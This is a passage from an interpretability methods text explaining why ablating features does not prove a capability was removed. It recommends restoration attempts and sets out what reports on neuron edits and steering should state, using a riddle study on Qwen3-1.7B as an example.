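Saying that an edit removed a capability is a much stronger claim than saying it changed some outputs. By the hitting-set argument, the edit removes the capability only if the removed features include at least one from every set that can preserve the behaviour, anywhere in the model and on any relevant prompt. Testing one pool of features on one set of prompts cannot establish this.

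An edit can easily leave a behaviour in place. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the wrong one on most prompts without its name-mover heads and their documented backups.

A behaviour can also stop but be easy to restore. In the earlier surplus example, removing B, C and D leaves a margin of −1, so anything that adds slightly more than one point, such as a hint in the prompt or a weak feature outside the pool, would restore the answer. Reported accuracy would be 0 per cent whether the margin was −1 or −10.

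A developer who claims that an edit has removed a capability should try to bring it back. They can reword the prompts, add worked examples, steer with the remaining features and repeat the search for backups with the edit in place. They should also check whether the SAE's reconstruction error still carries the information. If any of these attempts succeeds, the edit has made the behaviour less likely on the original prompts but hasn't removed the capability.

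### What a report should state

Yavuz's study of two-step riddles is a good example to follow because it includes most of the details a reader needs to judge a claim about a group of neurons. The table uses his results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| candidate pool | 12 neurons per riddle, at the last token |
| removal or replacement | values from the first step of the riddle |
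| threshold | the model scores the intermediate answer above the final one, with ties not counted |
| clean margin (before the intervention) | at least 1, and plotted for each riddle whose answer flipped |
| controls | 12 random neurons, and values from other riddles |
| sizes of sufficient subsets | one to six neurons, with disjoint subsets in some riddles |
| search for backups | all subsets of the 12, but no search outside them |

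Yavuz also wrote down his definitions and decision rules before each step, listed the changes he made after seeing data, and reported the numerical error.

A report on steering should also state the coefficient, the length of the combined steering vector relative to the normal activations, and the feature's usual activation on the same prompts. It should compare the result with the results of steering along random directions and single features, using vectors of the same length, and report the effects on unrelated tasks and text quality.

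A report should describe any search for backups or state that there wasn't one. "Removing the feature had no effect" leaves open whether something else took over. If the report adds that removing the feature still had no effect after the ten strongest other candidates had been removed, and names those ten, the reader knows which substitutes the test could have exposed.
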